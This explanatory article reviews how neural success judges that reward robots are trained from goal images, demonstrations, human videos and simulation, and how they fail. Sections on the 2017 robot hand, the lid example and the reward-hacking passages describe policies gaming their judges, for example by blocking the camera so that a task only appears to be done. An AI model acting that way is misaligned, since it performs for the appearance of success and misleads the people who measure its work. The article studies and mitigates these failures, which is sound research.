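# Neural networks that judge whether a robot completed its task: how they are trained from video and simulation, and how they fail

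## What a learned success judge is and how a robot can fool it

In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot learns a task by trial and error, and each attempt is graded. A program called the policy, usually a neural network, chooses the robot's actions. Each recorded attempt, or rollout, receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that later rollouts receive higher rewards. In a growing body of robotics research, the reward comes from a second neural network, called a judge, which takes camera images of the attempt and estimates whether the robot completed the task or how far it got. Papers also call a judge a success detector, success classifier or critic. A judge whose output is used to train a robot is a reward model.

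Judges make mistakes, and a robot can learn to exploit them. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People compared video clips of the hand's behaviour, a network learned a reward from their choices, and RL trained the hand on that reward. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this worked because people saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

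### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method used to train the hand comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, and an RL algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward. In the second, the software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a person marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The third fits the reward predictor to all the comparisons gathered so far.

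The fitting step uses a standard model of paired choices, closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Add up the predicted reward over the first clip and call the total A; do the same for the second and call it B. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training changes the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. They averaged several predictors and asked people to judge the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

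On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained by RL on the tasks' true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

In another experiment relevant to success judges, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, so the predictor stayed fixed while the policy kept changing. The results were poor. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. They attribute this to the policy continually moving into situations that the early clips did not cover, where the predictor has captured only part of the true reward.

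The Pong failure and the robot hand look alike but have different causes. In the Pong runs, a program with access to the true score supplied the comparisons, so the labels were correct, but they did not cover the situations the policy reached later. With the hand, people were misled and gave wrong labels. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between mistaken human feedback and a reward model that generalises badly. The two causes call for different remedies. New comparisons can correct a predictor whose training data no longer matches the policy's behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback should continue throughout training. But more comparisons from the same camera angle would presumably have kept rewarding the hand for hiding the object, whereas the white lines changed what people could see.

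### Why use a camera at all

Suppose a robot's task is to put a lid on a pot. In a simulator this is easy to check, because the simulator stores the positions of the lid and the pot, and a few lines of code can compare them. This comparison gives a ground-truth reward, which is a reward based on the actual outcome. On a real kitchen counter, there are no stored positions to compare.

Laboratories have worked around this with extra hardware. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists motion sensors on door handles, scales under objects and motion-capture markers. Sensors work well for a door, but a cloth or a rope would need them along its whole length, and food or loose grains are even harder to instrument. The sensors are also usually unavailable outside the laboratory, so the robot cannot continue learning after deployment.

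A person could watch every attempt instead, which gives good rewards but takes a lot of time. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice in real-robot RL as one between human labeling of episodes and hand-written reward formulas, which take a long time to tune and break easily. Judging success from camera images is attractive by comparison, because many policies already act on those images and one network might in principle judge many tasks.

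A robot can fool a success check even when the check uses the exact state of the scene. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. The height was measured correctly, but it was a poor test of whether the blocks were stacked. A camera-based judge can also rely on a poor test, and it can measure the scene incorrectly as well.

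### Where the labels come from, and the missing failures

To train a judge, somebody has to supply images or videos together with the right answer. Five sources recur in this research.

| Source of labels | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the finished task | Cheap examples of the goal | Failures, and any record of how the scene came about |
| Demonstrations | Whole recordings of the task on a robot | Failures, and the clumsy states that a learning robot passes through |
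| Videos of people | Great variety of objects and places | Robot arms and grippers, and usually failures |
| Simulator state | Exact labels for successes and failures alike | Real images, and tasks that are hard to simulate |
| Human scores of robot attempts | Real failures with a considered grade | Quantity, variety of robots, and protection against misleading views |

The first three rows share the same gap. People record demonstrations to show a robot what to do, so they keep the good ones. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, is the largest example here. Lee and colleagues gave the top score to every recording they took from it, since all of them were successes. They took failures from RoboArena, where human evaluators set tasks for competing policies and score how far each one gets. Those failures are real and varied, but they all come from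 one robot platform.

A judge trained only on successes can score a scene by how closely it resembles them. If the gripper is close to a pot and its lid, the image looks much like the training images, whether or not the lid is on. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Its judge is a vision-language model (VLM), a large model pretrained on images and text that can answer questions about a video. The judge outputs a progress score, an estimate of how much of the task the robot has done. The normal training set included simulated recordings with injected random actions, so that attempts went wrong and sometimes recovered. The researchers also trained a second version on expert recordings only, but kept some reversed clips to represent lost progress. Policies trained with this second version exploited the judge's errors substantially more often. The reversed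 clips did not make up for the lack of failed attempts, and this version gave inflated scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

### Two faults, and some arithmetic

A judge can misclassify attempts, and anyone with a set of labelled videos can measure how often it does. A policy in training can also shift towards the attempts that the judge gets wrong, and a fixed set of videos recorded beforehand may contain few or none of those.

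A judge's ordinary errors do more damage than their rate suggests when a robot has just started learning, because it rarely succeeds. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures will reward 45 successes and 95 failures. That means 95 of its 140 rewards, or 68%, go to failures.

The judge gets 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A useless judge that rejected every attempt would score 95%, because only 5% of attempts succeed. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, is therefore the better figure to quote. It is 0.90 for the first judge and 0.50 for the useless one. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) avoids overall accuracy for the same reason and reports the share of real failures that a detector catches.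 Balanced accuracy still doesn't show that 68% of the attempts the first judge accepts are failures, because that share also depends on how often the robot succeeds.

If the judge's error rates stay the same, the picture improves as the policy does:

| True success rate | Successes rewarded per 1,000 attempts | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards going to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
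| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 25% | 225 | 75 | 25% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 3% |

The table's low success rates are realistic starting points. Before RL, Lee and colleagues' policies on a real robot arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. The policies in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started at 17.2% on a simulated drawer task and 10.8% on the physical version. So the judge's rewards are least trustworthy early in training, when the policy has the most to learn from them.

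Wrongly passing a failure (a false positive) also distorts the rewards far more than missing a success. If the judge in the example recognised every success instead of 90%, the share of rewards going to failures would fall only from 68% to 66%. If it still recognised 90% of successes but wrongly passed 1% of failures instead of 10%, the share would fall to about 17%. VLMs seem prone to false positives, at least judging by *VLAW* (2026), which found that one answered yes too readily when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

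In experiments, too, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Lin and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach points in space and deliberately corrupted its reward, turning a fixed share of negative rewards positive in some runs and positive ones negative in others. The arm still learned when a very large share of its positive rewards was turned negative, but its performance fell sharply with more false positives. A missed success slows learning, but other successes are still rewarded, whereas a rewarded failure trains the policy to return to a state where the task is not done.

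In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same asymmetry in game worlds where a VLM rewarded agents by comparing their behaviour with written instructions. These agents often did worse than agents rewarded only for seeing something new. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the VLM-rewarded agents came to favour the easiest actions that earned rewards, such as moving in a certain direction, and neglected harder actions that needed more precise timing.

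Judges have other uses in which occasional errors can be harmless. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) uses a detector only to trigger a robot's move to its next command. Corrupting 10% of the detector's outputs did not hurt performance, but higher rates of false positives cut it drastically.

### Reward hacking

If the judge errs equally often on every kind of failure, as assumed in the table above, the average reward per attempt is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the true success rate. A policy can therefore raise its average reward only by succeeding more often, even though individual rewards are noisy.

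Real errors cluster. In the same 1,000 attempts, the 95 wrongly passed failures might all be ones in which the gripper blocks the camera's view of the pot. If the judge passes every attempt of this kind and rejects all other failures, it still recognises 90% of successes and passes 10% of failures. But a policy that put the lid on every time would earn 900 rewards per 1,000 attempts, while a policy that blocked the view every time would earn 1,000. A training procedure that perfectly maximised reward would therefore teach the robot to block the view instead of putting the lid on the pot.

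This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. Neither the 2017 hand nor any other policy has to intend to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded. The idea predates today's judges. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a hypothetical from 2016 in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras.

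Formal definitions are narrower, and they disagree. A 2022 definition, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates, considers only the measured reward, which is hackable if it scores some policy above a truly better one. The lid judge meets this definition because it scores 1,000 blocked views above 1,000 lids. But training may never find such a pair of policies, so *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking by its result, a fall in true performance caused by optimising the measured reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a version in which the policy with the highest measured reward must truly perform worse than a given reference policy.

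The broad definition is more useful for robots. Luo and colleagues trained policies whose true success rate rose even as the policies handled the wrong object increasingly often. A definition that requires true performance to fall would exclude this behavior.

A failure can also harm training even when it scores lower than a success. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that a policy can improve toward a bad outcome and then stall near it if that outcome scores above the policy's current average but below the best outcome. Progress scores seem especially prone to this problem because they give partial credit by design.

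Stronger models are still vulnerable to reward hacking. Schroeder and colleagues let robots learn from scratch on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with a judge's output as the only reward. Policies reached a true success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, and 24 with the researchers' own specialised judge. To find out why policies failed, the researchers compared perceived success, which is the progress the judge reported, with true success. Under the two general models, perceived success was mostly high and true success low, which indicates reward hacking. Under the specialised judge, both were more often low. That judge usually detected that the robot had not done the task, but its scores were sometimes too flat or too noisy for a policy to learn from. The two problems need different fixes. A high score can mean either that the robot succeeded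 or that its policy exploited the judge, and distinguishing the two requires a ground-truth reward, which on a real robot usually means a person checking the result.

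## A classifier trained on pictures of the finished task

Photographs of a finished task are about the easiest training data to collect for a classifier that judges success. A person puts the lid on the pot and takes some pictures, without having to show the robot how to do it. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) built a reward from such examples in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier while the robot learns, using the robot's own attempts as examples of failure.

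### Training the classifier once

The obvious way to use goal pictures is to train an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. Researchers label the goal pictures 1 and a set of other pictures 0, train a network to output the probability p that a picture shows success, then freeze the network and start RL. The usual reward is log p, which is close to zero when p is high (−0.1 at p = 0.9) and strongly negative when p is low (−4.6 at p = 0.01).

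Choosing the other pictures is difficult. In Fu and colleagues' baseline, they came from a policy that moved at random. Such a policy rarely does anything that resembles the task, so the classifier only has to separate finished tasks from aimless movement. Many states belong to neither group, and the classifier's output for them depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. RL then searches for states with a high output, and over thousands of attempts it is likely to find some that have nothing to do with the task.

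In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, Singh (2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The policy learned to move the arm in a peculiar way that was missing from the classifier's negative examples, and the classifier's output reached 1.0 although the task was not done. According to Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a frozen classifier avoids this only if its negatives cover the full range of states, which nobody can photograph in advance. The frozen reward predictor of 2017 failed at Pong for much the same reason.

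### How VICE works

Fu and colleagues replace the reward with an *event*, such as "the lid is on the pot", which either happens or doesn't at each time step. The probability that it happens at step t, given the state of the scene and the robot's action, is p_t. The policy should make the event likely, which can mean two things.

It can mean that the event should happen at every step, which suits tasks such as balancing. The probability of this is the product of all the p_t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this version amounts to ordinary RL with log p_t as the reward, plus a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. Or the event should happen at least once, which suits most tasks with an end. That probability is

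1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_T).

The every-step and at-least-once versions can rank the same attempts differently. Suppose one attempt has event probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three steps, and another has 0.5 at each step. The chance of the event at every step is 0.9% for the first and 12.5% for the second. The chance of at least one event is 92% for the first and 87.5% for the second. In a test where a simulated arm threw a block at a target, with probabilities set by hand, the two versions gave almost the same average distance from the target. At its nearest point, the block was 0.25 from the target with the at-least-once version and 0.36 with the every-step version.

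Usually nobody can write down p_t, and the method has to learn it from the success examples. VICE does this with a classifier that separates the user's examples from the policy's behaviour. The classifier has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here s is the state, a is the action, and D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the user's examples. The network learns p(s, a). The other term, π(a|s), is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s, which the software can read directly from the policy. Training then repeats three steps:

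1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to tell these from the user's success examples, with the policy's data as negatives.
3. Update the policy to collect more reward from the new classifier.

The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a|s). The first term is the learned judgement of the task, and the second is the bonus for varied actions.

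This example shows why the formula includes the policy's probability. Suppose p(s, a) is 0.6 for a good action that the policy currently chooses 20% of the time. Then D = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. After more training the policy chooses this action 60% of the time, and D falls to 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the user's examples, which is the aim of training. But p(s, a), the learned score for the action, is still 0.6. In an ordinary classifier, the network would have had to lower its score for the good action to bring D down to 0.5.

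The loop also deals with exploits. Suppose the policy gets a high score by blocking the camera. The resulting images enter the next round of training as negatives, so their score drops and the policy has to change. A policy trained with VICE can still find false positives, but each should be short-lived. *SERL* (2024), which describes a software package for RL on real robots, compares the arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes while another learns to detect them.

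### Results against the frozen classifier

Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to cross a small maze, seen from above in 64 × 64 pixel images. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. In the third, an arm had to push a cylinder to a goal. The ant's classifier received joint angles and coordinates instead of images. They also trained policies on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, using the every-step version of the objective.

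| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True outcome as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The maze result is weak evidence, because results varied between runs by about as much as they differed between the two methods. The other two gaps are much clearer. With the frozen classifier, the ant started 3 metres from the goal and finished 2.71 metres away, so it made little progress. Under the at-least-once objective it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than it started, while with VICE it finished 0.62 metres away.

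On the ant and pusher tasks, VICE also did better than training with the true outcome as the reward. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else gives no guidance to a policy that never reaches the goal, whereas the classifier's score can rise gradually as the robot approaches it. On the pusher task, VICE performed about as well as a hand-written reward formula based on the exact positions of the arm and the object.

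### When successes become negatives

VICE labels every picture from the policy as negative (0), which is nearly always correct early in training. Once the robot starts to succeed, the classifier receives pictures of the finished task labeled 1 if they came from the user and 0 if they came from the policy.

The damage is easiest to see in a plain image classifier without the action term. Suppose each training batch is half goal pictures and half recent pictures from the policy. For any kind of scene, let g be its share of the goal pictures and q its share of the policy's pictures. The best possible classifier then outputs g/(g + q). For the lid and the pot, with every goal picture showing the lid on, this gives:

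| What the policy currently does | Score for lid on pot | Score for blocked view | Score for lid on counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lid on the counter every time | 1.00 | no data | 0 |
| Blocks the view 90% of the time, otherwise leaves the lid on the counter | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the lid on 90% of the time, otherwise leaves it on the counter | 0.53 | no data | 0 |

The score for a real success falls from 1.00 to 0.53, but it stays well above the score for leaving the lid on the counter. Policy training depends on differences in reward, so it still favors putting the lid on. Even if the policy succeeded every time, the score would fall only to 0.50, because half of each batch consists of the user's goal pictures. With five policy pictures for every goal picture, it would fall to 0.17.

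The "no data" entries are more worrying. In the first row, the classifier has not been trained on blocked views and could give them any score, as a frozen classifier could. In the last row, the policy has stopped blocking the view, so those pictures have dropped out of the recent negatives and the classifier may gradually stop giving them low scores. Real successes now score only 0.53, so a blocked view would need only 0.54 to outscore them. Keeping old negatives in the training set should help. If the negatives came from the robot's whole history, and 30% of that history showed the lid on the pot, a success would score 0.77 and the blocked views would stay at 0.

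The action term in the original formula corrects for part of this problem. It accounts for how often the policy chooses an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the negatives are therefore biased and that their justification of the classifier is approximate. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) drops the action term and uses the classifier's log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), as the reward. On this scale, a success with a score of 0.53 earns about 0.1 and a scene with a score of 0.01 earns −4.6, so the reward still favors the success.

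A classifier can also separate successes from failures too well. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which used VICE on real robots, points out that telling goal pictures from a robot's early attempts is much easier than reaching the goal. If the classifier separates the two perfectly, every attempt scores near zero and the policy gets no signal about which was better. The remedy is to regularise the classifier, which limits how sharply it can separate its examples. One common technique, *mixup*, trains it on blended pictures. A blend of 70% goal image and 30% failure image is labelled 0.7, which encourages scores to change gradually between the two.

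*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) raises a more basic objection, that the ideal classifier's score depends on which successes the user happened to supply as well as on whether a state is a success. Suppose a book may go into either of two slots on a shelf, and the user photographs the left slot three times as often as the right. If the policy visits both equally often, the left slot earns more reward. Without further assumptions, maximising VICE's reward therefore need not maximise the chance of success. This seems tolerable when every photographed outcome is acceptable, since the policy only learns to prefer some successes over others. It matters more if the outcome photographed most often is much harder to reach than the others.

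### Asking a person about selected images

The original VICE was impractical for a real robot. The pusher trained for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 samples each. At the pace of the real arm that Singh and colleagues later used for a similar pushing task, those 10 million steps would take about 100 days nonstop. VICE also needed thousands of success examples, and each had to include both the state and the robot's action, which a photograph does not show.

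Singh and colleagues changed three things. They replaced the RL algorithm with soft actor-critic, which stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. They also drew the classifier's negatives from this buffer. For each goal picture, they sampled the missing action from the current policy. Finally, at fixed intervals, the system showed a person one image to label as a success or failure.

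The person sees only a tiny fraction of the images, so it matters which ones are chosen. Singh and colleagues chose the image with the highest success score since the last question. They found that a standard approach, picking the images the classifier is least certain about, did not work very well. Only images with high scores can be false positives, and these are also the images that the policy is learning to produce. Asking about an image with a middling score might improve the classifier's general accuracy, but it would do less to stop the policy from exploiting the classifier.

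If the person confirms a success, the system adds the image to the goal pictures. This adds variety to a small initial set and partly fixes the labelling problem, because some of the robot's own successes now count as positives. If the person says no, the system does nothing, since the image is already among the negatives.

Singh and colleagues tested the combined method, VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries"), on a real seven-jointed Sawyer arm. The policy received only 84 × 84 pixel camera images. The three tasks were to push a mug fully onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and place a book in any empty slot on a shelf. Each task started with 80 pictures of success.

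| | Mug pushing | Cloth draping | Book placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Training time | about 1.5 hours | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| Success with VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Success with VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Success with frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

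The person labelled at most 0.4% of the robot's steps. The method needed both the questions, which contributed most on the mug task, and the automatic negatives, which contributed most on the bookshelf task. The percentages are rough because each comes from only 10 trials, and a policy with a true success rate of 75% would still pass all 10 about 6% of the time. Luck in the trials is unlikely to explain the difference between 10 out of 10 and none out of 10, though, and the frozen classifier scored zero on all three tasks.

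Simulated tests with five runs per method had similar results. Starting from 10 goal images, VICE-RAQ opened a cabinet door in nearly every trial, while the frozen classifier failed in all but one run. Mixup considerably improved performance on opening the door and picking up a ball, but slightly worsened it on pushing.

The bookshelf task also shows an advantage of a classifier over a single target picture. The classifier accepted a book in any of the slots, so the robot usually chose the one nearest to where it started. A reward that measured similarity to one picture would have led the robot to put every book in the same slot.

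### Small classifiers in present-day robot training

Despite these results, many robot laboratories went back to a frozen classifier instead of adopting retraining. They trained it with better negative examples and kept a person standing by.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known example, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The system trains real robot arms in an hour or two. For each task, an operator steers the robot by remote control and presses a button whenever the task is complete. Images recorded at those moments become positive examples, and the rest become negatives. Operators typically collect about 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, which takes around five minutes. The classifier is ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on general images, with two layers added on top. It uses one to three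 camera views and gives a reward only when it detects completion.

On the ten task setups for which the HIL-SERL paper lists a classifier, accuracy ranges from 95% for installing a solid-state drive to 99% for passing an object between two arms. If the test images had the same mix of successes and failures as the training images, a classifier that rejected every image would score 83%. A small error rate per image can also become a large one per attempt, because the classifier checks every camera frame. An attempt at inserting a memory card can last 100 frames. If the classifier mistook 1% of failure images for successes, and its errors were independent, it would reward 63% of 100-frame attempts that never succeeded. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster and the true figure would be lower.

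The policies nevertheless reached 100% success on every task, across 100 trials each for the individual tasks, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7%. After the robot assembled a computer motherboard, the computer booted, which is good evidence that the classifier had been rewarding the right thing. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person rather than a classifier graded each attempt.

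The negative examples partly explain why a frozen classifier worked here when it had scored zero on the Sawyer arm. They came from a person carrying out the task, so they included the states just before completion, and Luo and colleagues added examples of mistaken classifications where necessary. It probably also helped that the policy had less freedom to wander. HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and half of each training batch comes from these and from moments when the operator took over. The operator intervenes often at first, which should keep the robot near states the classifier has seen. On three tasks compared more closely, policies trained with neither demonstrations nor corrections never succeeded. Human help therefore contributed a great deal to learning, but this result doesn't show whether it did so by improving exploration or by giving the policy fewer chances to exploit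 the classifier.

*PAKT* (2026) keeps the classifier frozen and puts more effort into the negative examples. Each task's dataset has about 3,000 negatives and 1,500 positives, and it deliberately includes near misses, such as a memory card that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly, or touches the wrong slot. A learning robot is likely to fail in these ways just before it succeeds, but a random policy would almost never produce such examples. The drawback is that somebody has to think of them beforehand.

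Other groups correct the classifier during training. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, note that a classifier with 95% precision in offline tests, meaning that 95% of the images it accepts are real successes, can still make many mistakes once RL begins. In their system, the operator corrects wrong verdicts with a foot pedal, and the classifier is retrained whenever there are new corrections. Unlike VICE, this adds labels that a person has checked, and it can fix missed successes as well as false positives. Zhao and colleagues call the correction critical for all the RL methods they trained. But their ablation tests removed parts of the policy's training and did not change the classifier, so how much the correction helps is unknown.

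*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to VICE. Its classifier keeps learning as the lighting and scene change. A frame becomes a positive training example only if a person confirms it. Every other frame is treated as negative, even if the classifier has just rewarded it, so the classifier cannot turn its own false positives into training examples of success.

This rule brings back the old weakness, because a real success that the operator doesn't confirm becomes a negative. Zhang and colleagues state the effect as a formula:

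probability of confirmation = (chance that the operator confirms a success) × (probability of success).

If the operator confirms 80% of successes in every situation, all scores shrink by the same factor and the scenes keep the same ranking. But if the operator confirms most successes under bright light and few under dim light, the classifier may learn to score bright scenes higher. Zhang and colleagues accept this bias towards missed successes because a false positive can end an attempt early and corrupt what the policy learns from it.

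To limit the remaining false positives, the classifier gives a reward only when its score exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row. If it mistook 1% of frames for successes, and these errors were independent, a two-frame rule would cut the share of failed 100-frame attempts that receive a reward from 63% to about 1%. The rule helps much less if the same misleading view lasts for several frames. A retrained classifier must also exceed 0.92 balanced accuracy on held-out frames before the robot uses it. Even then, the classifier in use moves only a tenth of the way towards the new one at each update, so that the policy's reward does not change abruptly.

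In a candy-pushing task whose scene changed twice, the updated classifier's balanced agreement with the operator's confirmations was about 96% at the end. The frozen classifier's fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. In a longer task, stowing a medicine box, the figures were about 91% and 40%. These results somewhat overstate the updated classifier's performance, because the test frames came from the same pool as its training data and the operator's confirmations are an imperfect record of success.

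The robot's own success rate is a better test. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of candy-pushing trials and 73% of stowing trials. Without the classifier updates, the rates were 70% and 47%, and HIL-SERL's were 20% and 15%. Updating the classifier seems to have added 23 percentage points on candy pushing and 26 on stowing, although each figure comes from a single trained policy. Most of the advantage over HIL-SERL on candy pushing came from other parts of the system, which also trained the policy on artificially relit recordings.

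## A judge trained on videos of people

A VICE-style classifier learns one task, usually in one place, and needs new pictures for every new task. Videos of people offer much more variety. Something-Something-V2, a public collection, contains 220,837 videos of people performing 174 basic actions, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right, with all sorts of objects. Each video is labeled with its action. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, used part of this collection to train a single judge for many tasks. The user specifies a task by giving the judge one video of a person doing it.

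### Learning whether two videos show the same task

The method is called DVD, for domain-agnostic video discriminator. Its network takes two videos and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether they show the same task. Each training example has three videos, A, B and C. A and B show the same task and C shows a different one. If R is the network's score for a pair, training makes this sum as large as possible:

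log R(A, B) + log(1 − R(A, C)).

Suppose video A shows a robot closing a drawer, video B a person closing a box, and video C a person pushing a cup. Training raises the network's score for the pair A and B and lowers it for the pair A and C. The drawer and the box look different, so the network can only score such pairs correctly by recognizing the act of closing.

A video encoder, pretrained on the whole Something-Something collection and then frozen, turns each video into a list of numbers. The researchers trained only the small part of the network that compares two of these lists.

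Human videos greatly outnumbered robot videos. In simulation, Chen, Nair and Finn used 120 robot demonstrations for each of three tasks, and human videos of up to 15 tasks, with 853 to 3,170 videos per task. Robot videos would rarely have come up if every video had been equally likely to be picked, so the software picked a robot video about half the time.

The negative example, video C, usually shows another task done properly, whereas VICE's negatives came from the robot's own attempts. DVD therefore learns to tell closing from pushing, but gets little training in telling a closed drawer from one that the robot failed to close. A failed attempt at closing a drawer probably looks more like closing than like pushing a cup. The training examples closest to failures were videos of a human task called "poking something so lightly it doesn't move" and, in one experiment, robot videos in which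 no object moved.

### How the score selects actions

Chen, Nair and Finn did not train a policy on DVD's score. They used it to choose between plans:

1. The software samples 100 random sequences of robot actions.
2. A separate network predicts the video that each sequence would produce, starting from the current camera image.
3. DVD scores each predicted video against the user's video of a person.
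4. The robot carries out one of the five sequences with the highest scores.

The robot planned three times per trial in simulation but only once in the real world, where it sampled a second round of sequences concentrated around the 20 best from the first.

The prediction network needs data from each scene. The researchers recorded 10,000 random episodes in every simulated scene and let the real robot move around unattended for about 75 hours. The "new" scenes in which they tested DVD were therefore new only to the judge, since the prediction network already had data from them.

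Choosing from 100 plans also gives a robot less opportunity to exploit the judge than RL does. If DVD scores a bad plan too highly, the robot may carry it out once, but no policy learns to repeat it. DVD's results are therefore evidence about how well the judge generalises, but provide little evidence about how reliable it would be as the reward in a long training run.

### Tests in new scenes and on new tasks

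The simulated scenes contained a robot arm, a drawer, a faucet and a coffee machine with a cup. In the first experiment, the judge had been trained on robot videos of all three test tasks, but the researchers then changed the colours, the camera angle and finally the arrangement of the objects. Adding human videos to the training raised the success rate by an average of about 20 percentage points compared with training on robot videos alone.

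The second experiment kept the original scene and changed the tasks. The robot videos showed the arm opening the drawer, moving something from right to left, and moving nothing. The test tasks were to close the drawer, turn the faucet to the right and push the cup away from the camera. The table gives success rates over three sets of 100 trials.

| Training videos | Close drawer | Turn faucet | Push cup | Average |
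|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 9% | 32% | 20% |
| Robot only | 67% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66% | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59% | 17% | 56% | 44% |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 32% | 49% | 57% | 46% |

The robot-only judge did best on the drawer, but it probably didn't recognise the task. It failed almost completely on the faucet, which suggests that it sent the arm to the same area whatever the user's video showed. Adding human videos to the training data made the drawer results worse and the other two much better. Increasing the variety of those videos from nine tasks to twelve lowered the average.

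Success was also easy to achieve. The drawer started at 0.07 on the simulator's scale and counted as closed below 0.05, so the robot could succeed by pushing it less than a third of the way in. The judge could often pick out plans that moved the right object in the right direction, but these results don't show that it could tell a finished task from a half-finished one. Chen, Nair and Finn acknowledge that they tested only coarse tasks.

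For the real-robot test, the judge learned from 80 robot demonstrations of each of two tasks, recorded in a scene with a file cabinet. The researchers then replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. A WidowX200 arm had to close the kitchen's door, a familiar kind of task, and push a tissue box to the left, a new one. With a judge trained only on the robot demonstrations, the arm closed the door in 5 of 20 trials and pushed the box in 6 of 20. Random actions did about as well, succeeding in 5 of 20 trials on each task. When the judge's training also included videos of people doing six tasks, the arm closed the door in 13 trials and pushed the box in 14.

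Those are the best results from four judges trained with different amounts of human video, so they probably include some luck. Across all four judges, the robot succeeded in 39 of 80 trials on the door and 41 of 80 on the box. Both rates are about 50%, still well above the 25% and 30% with the robot-only judge.

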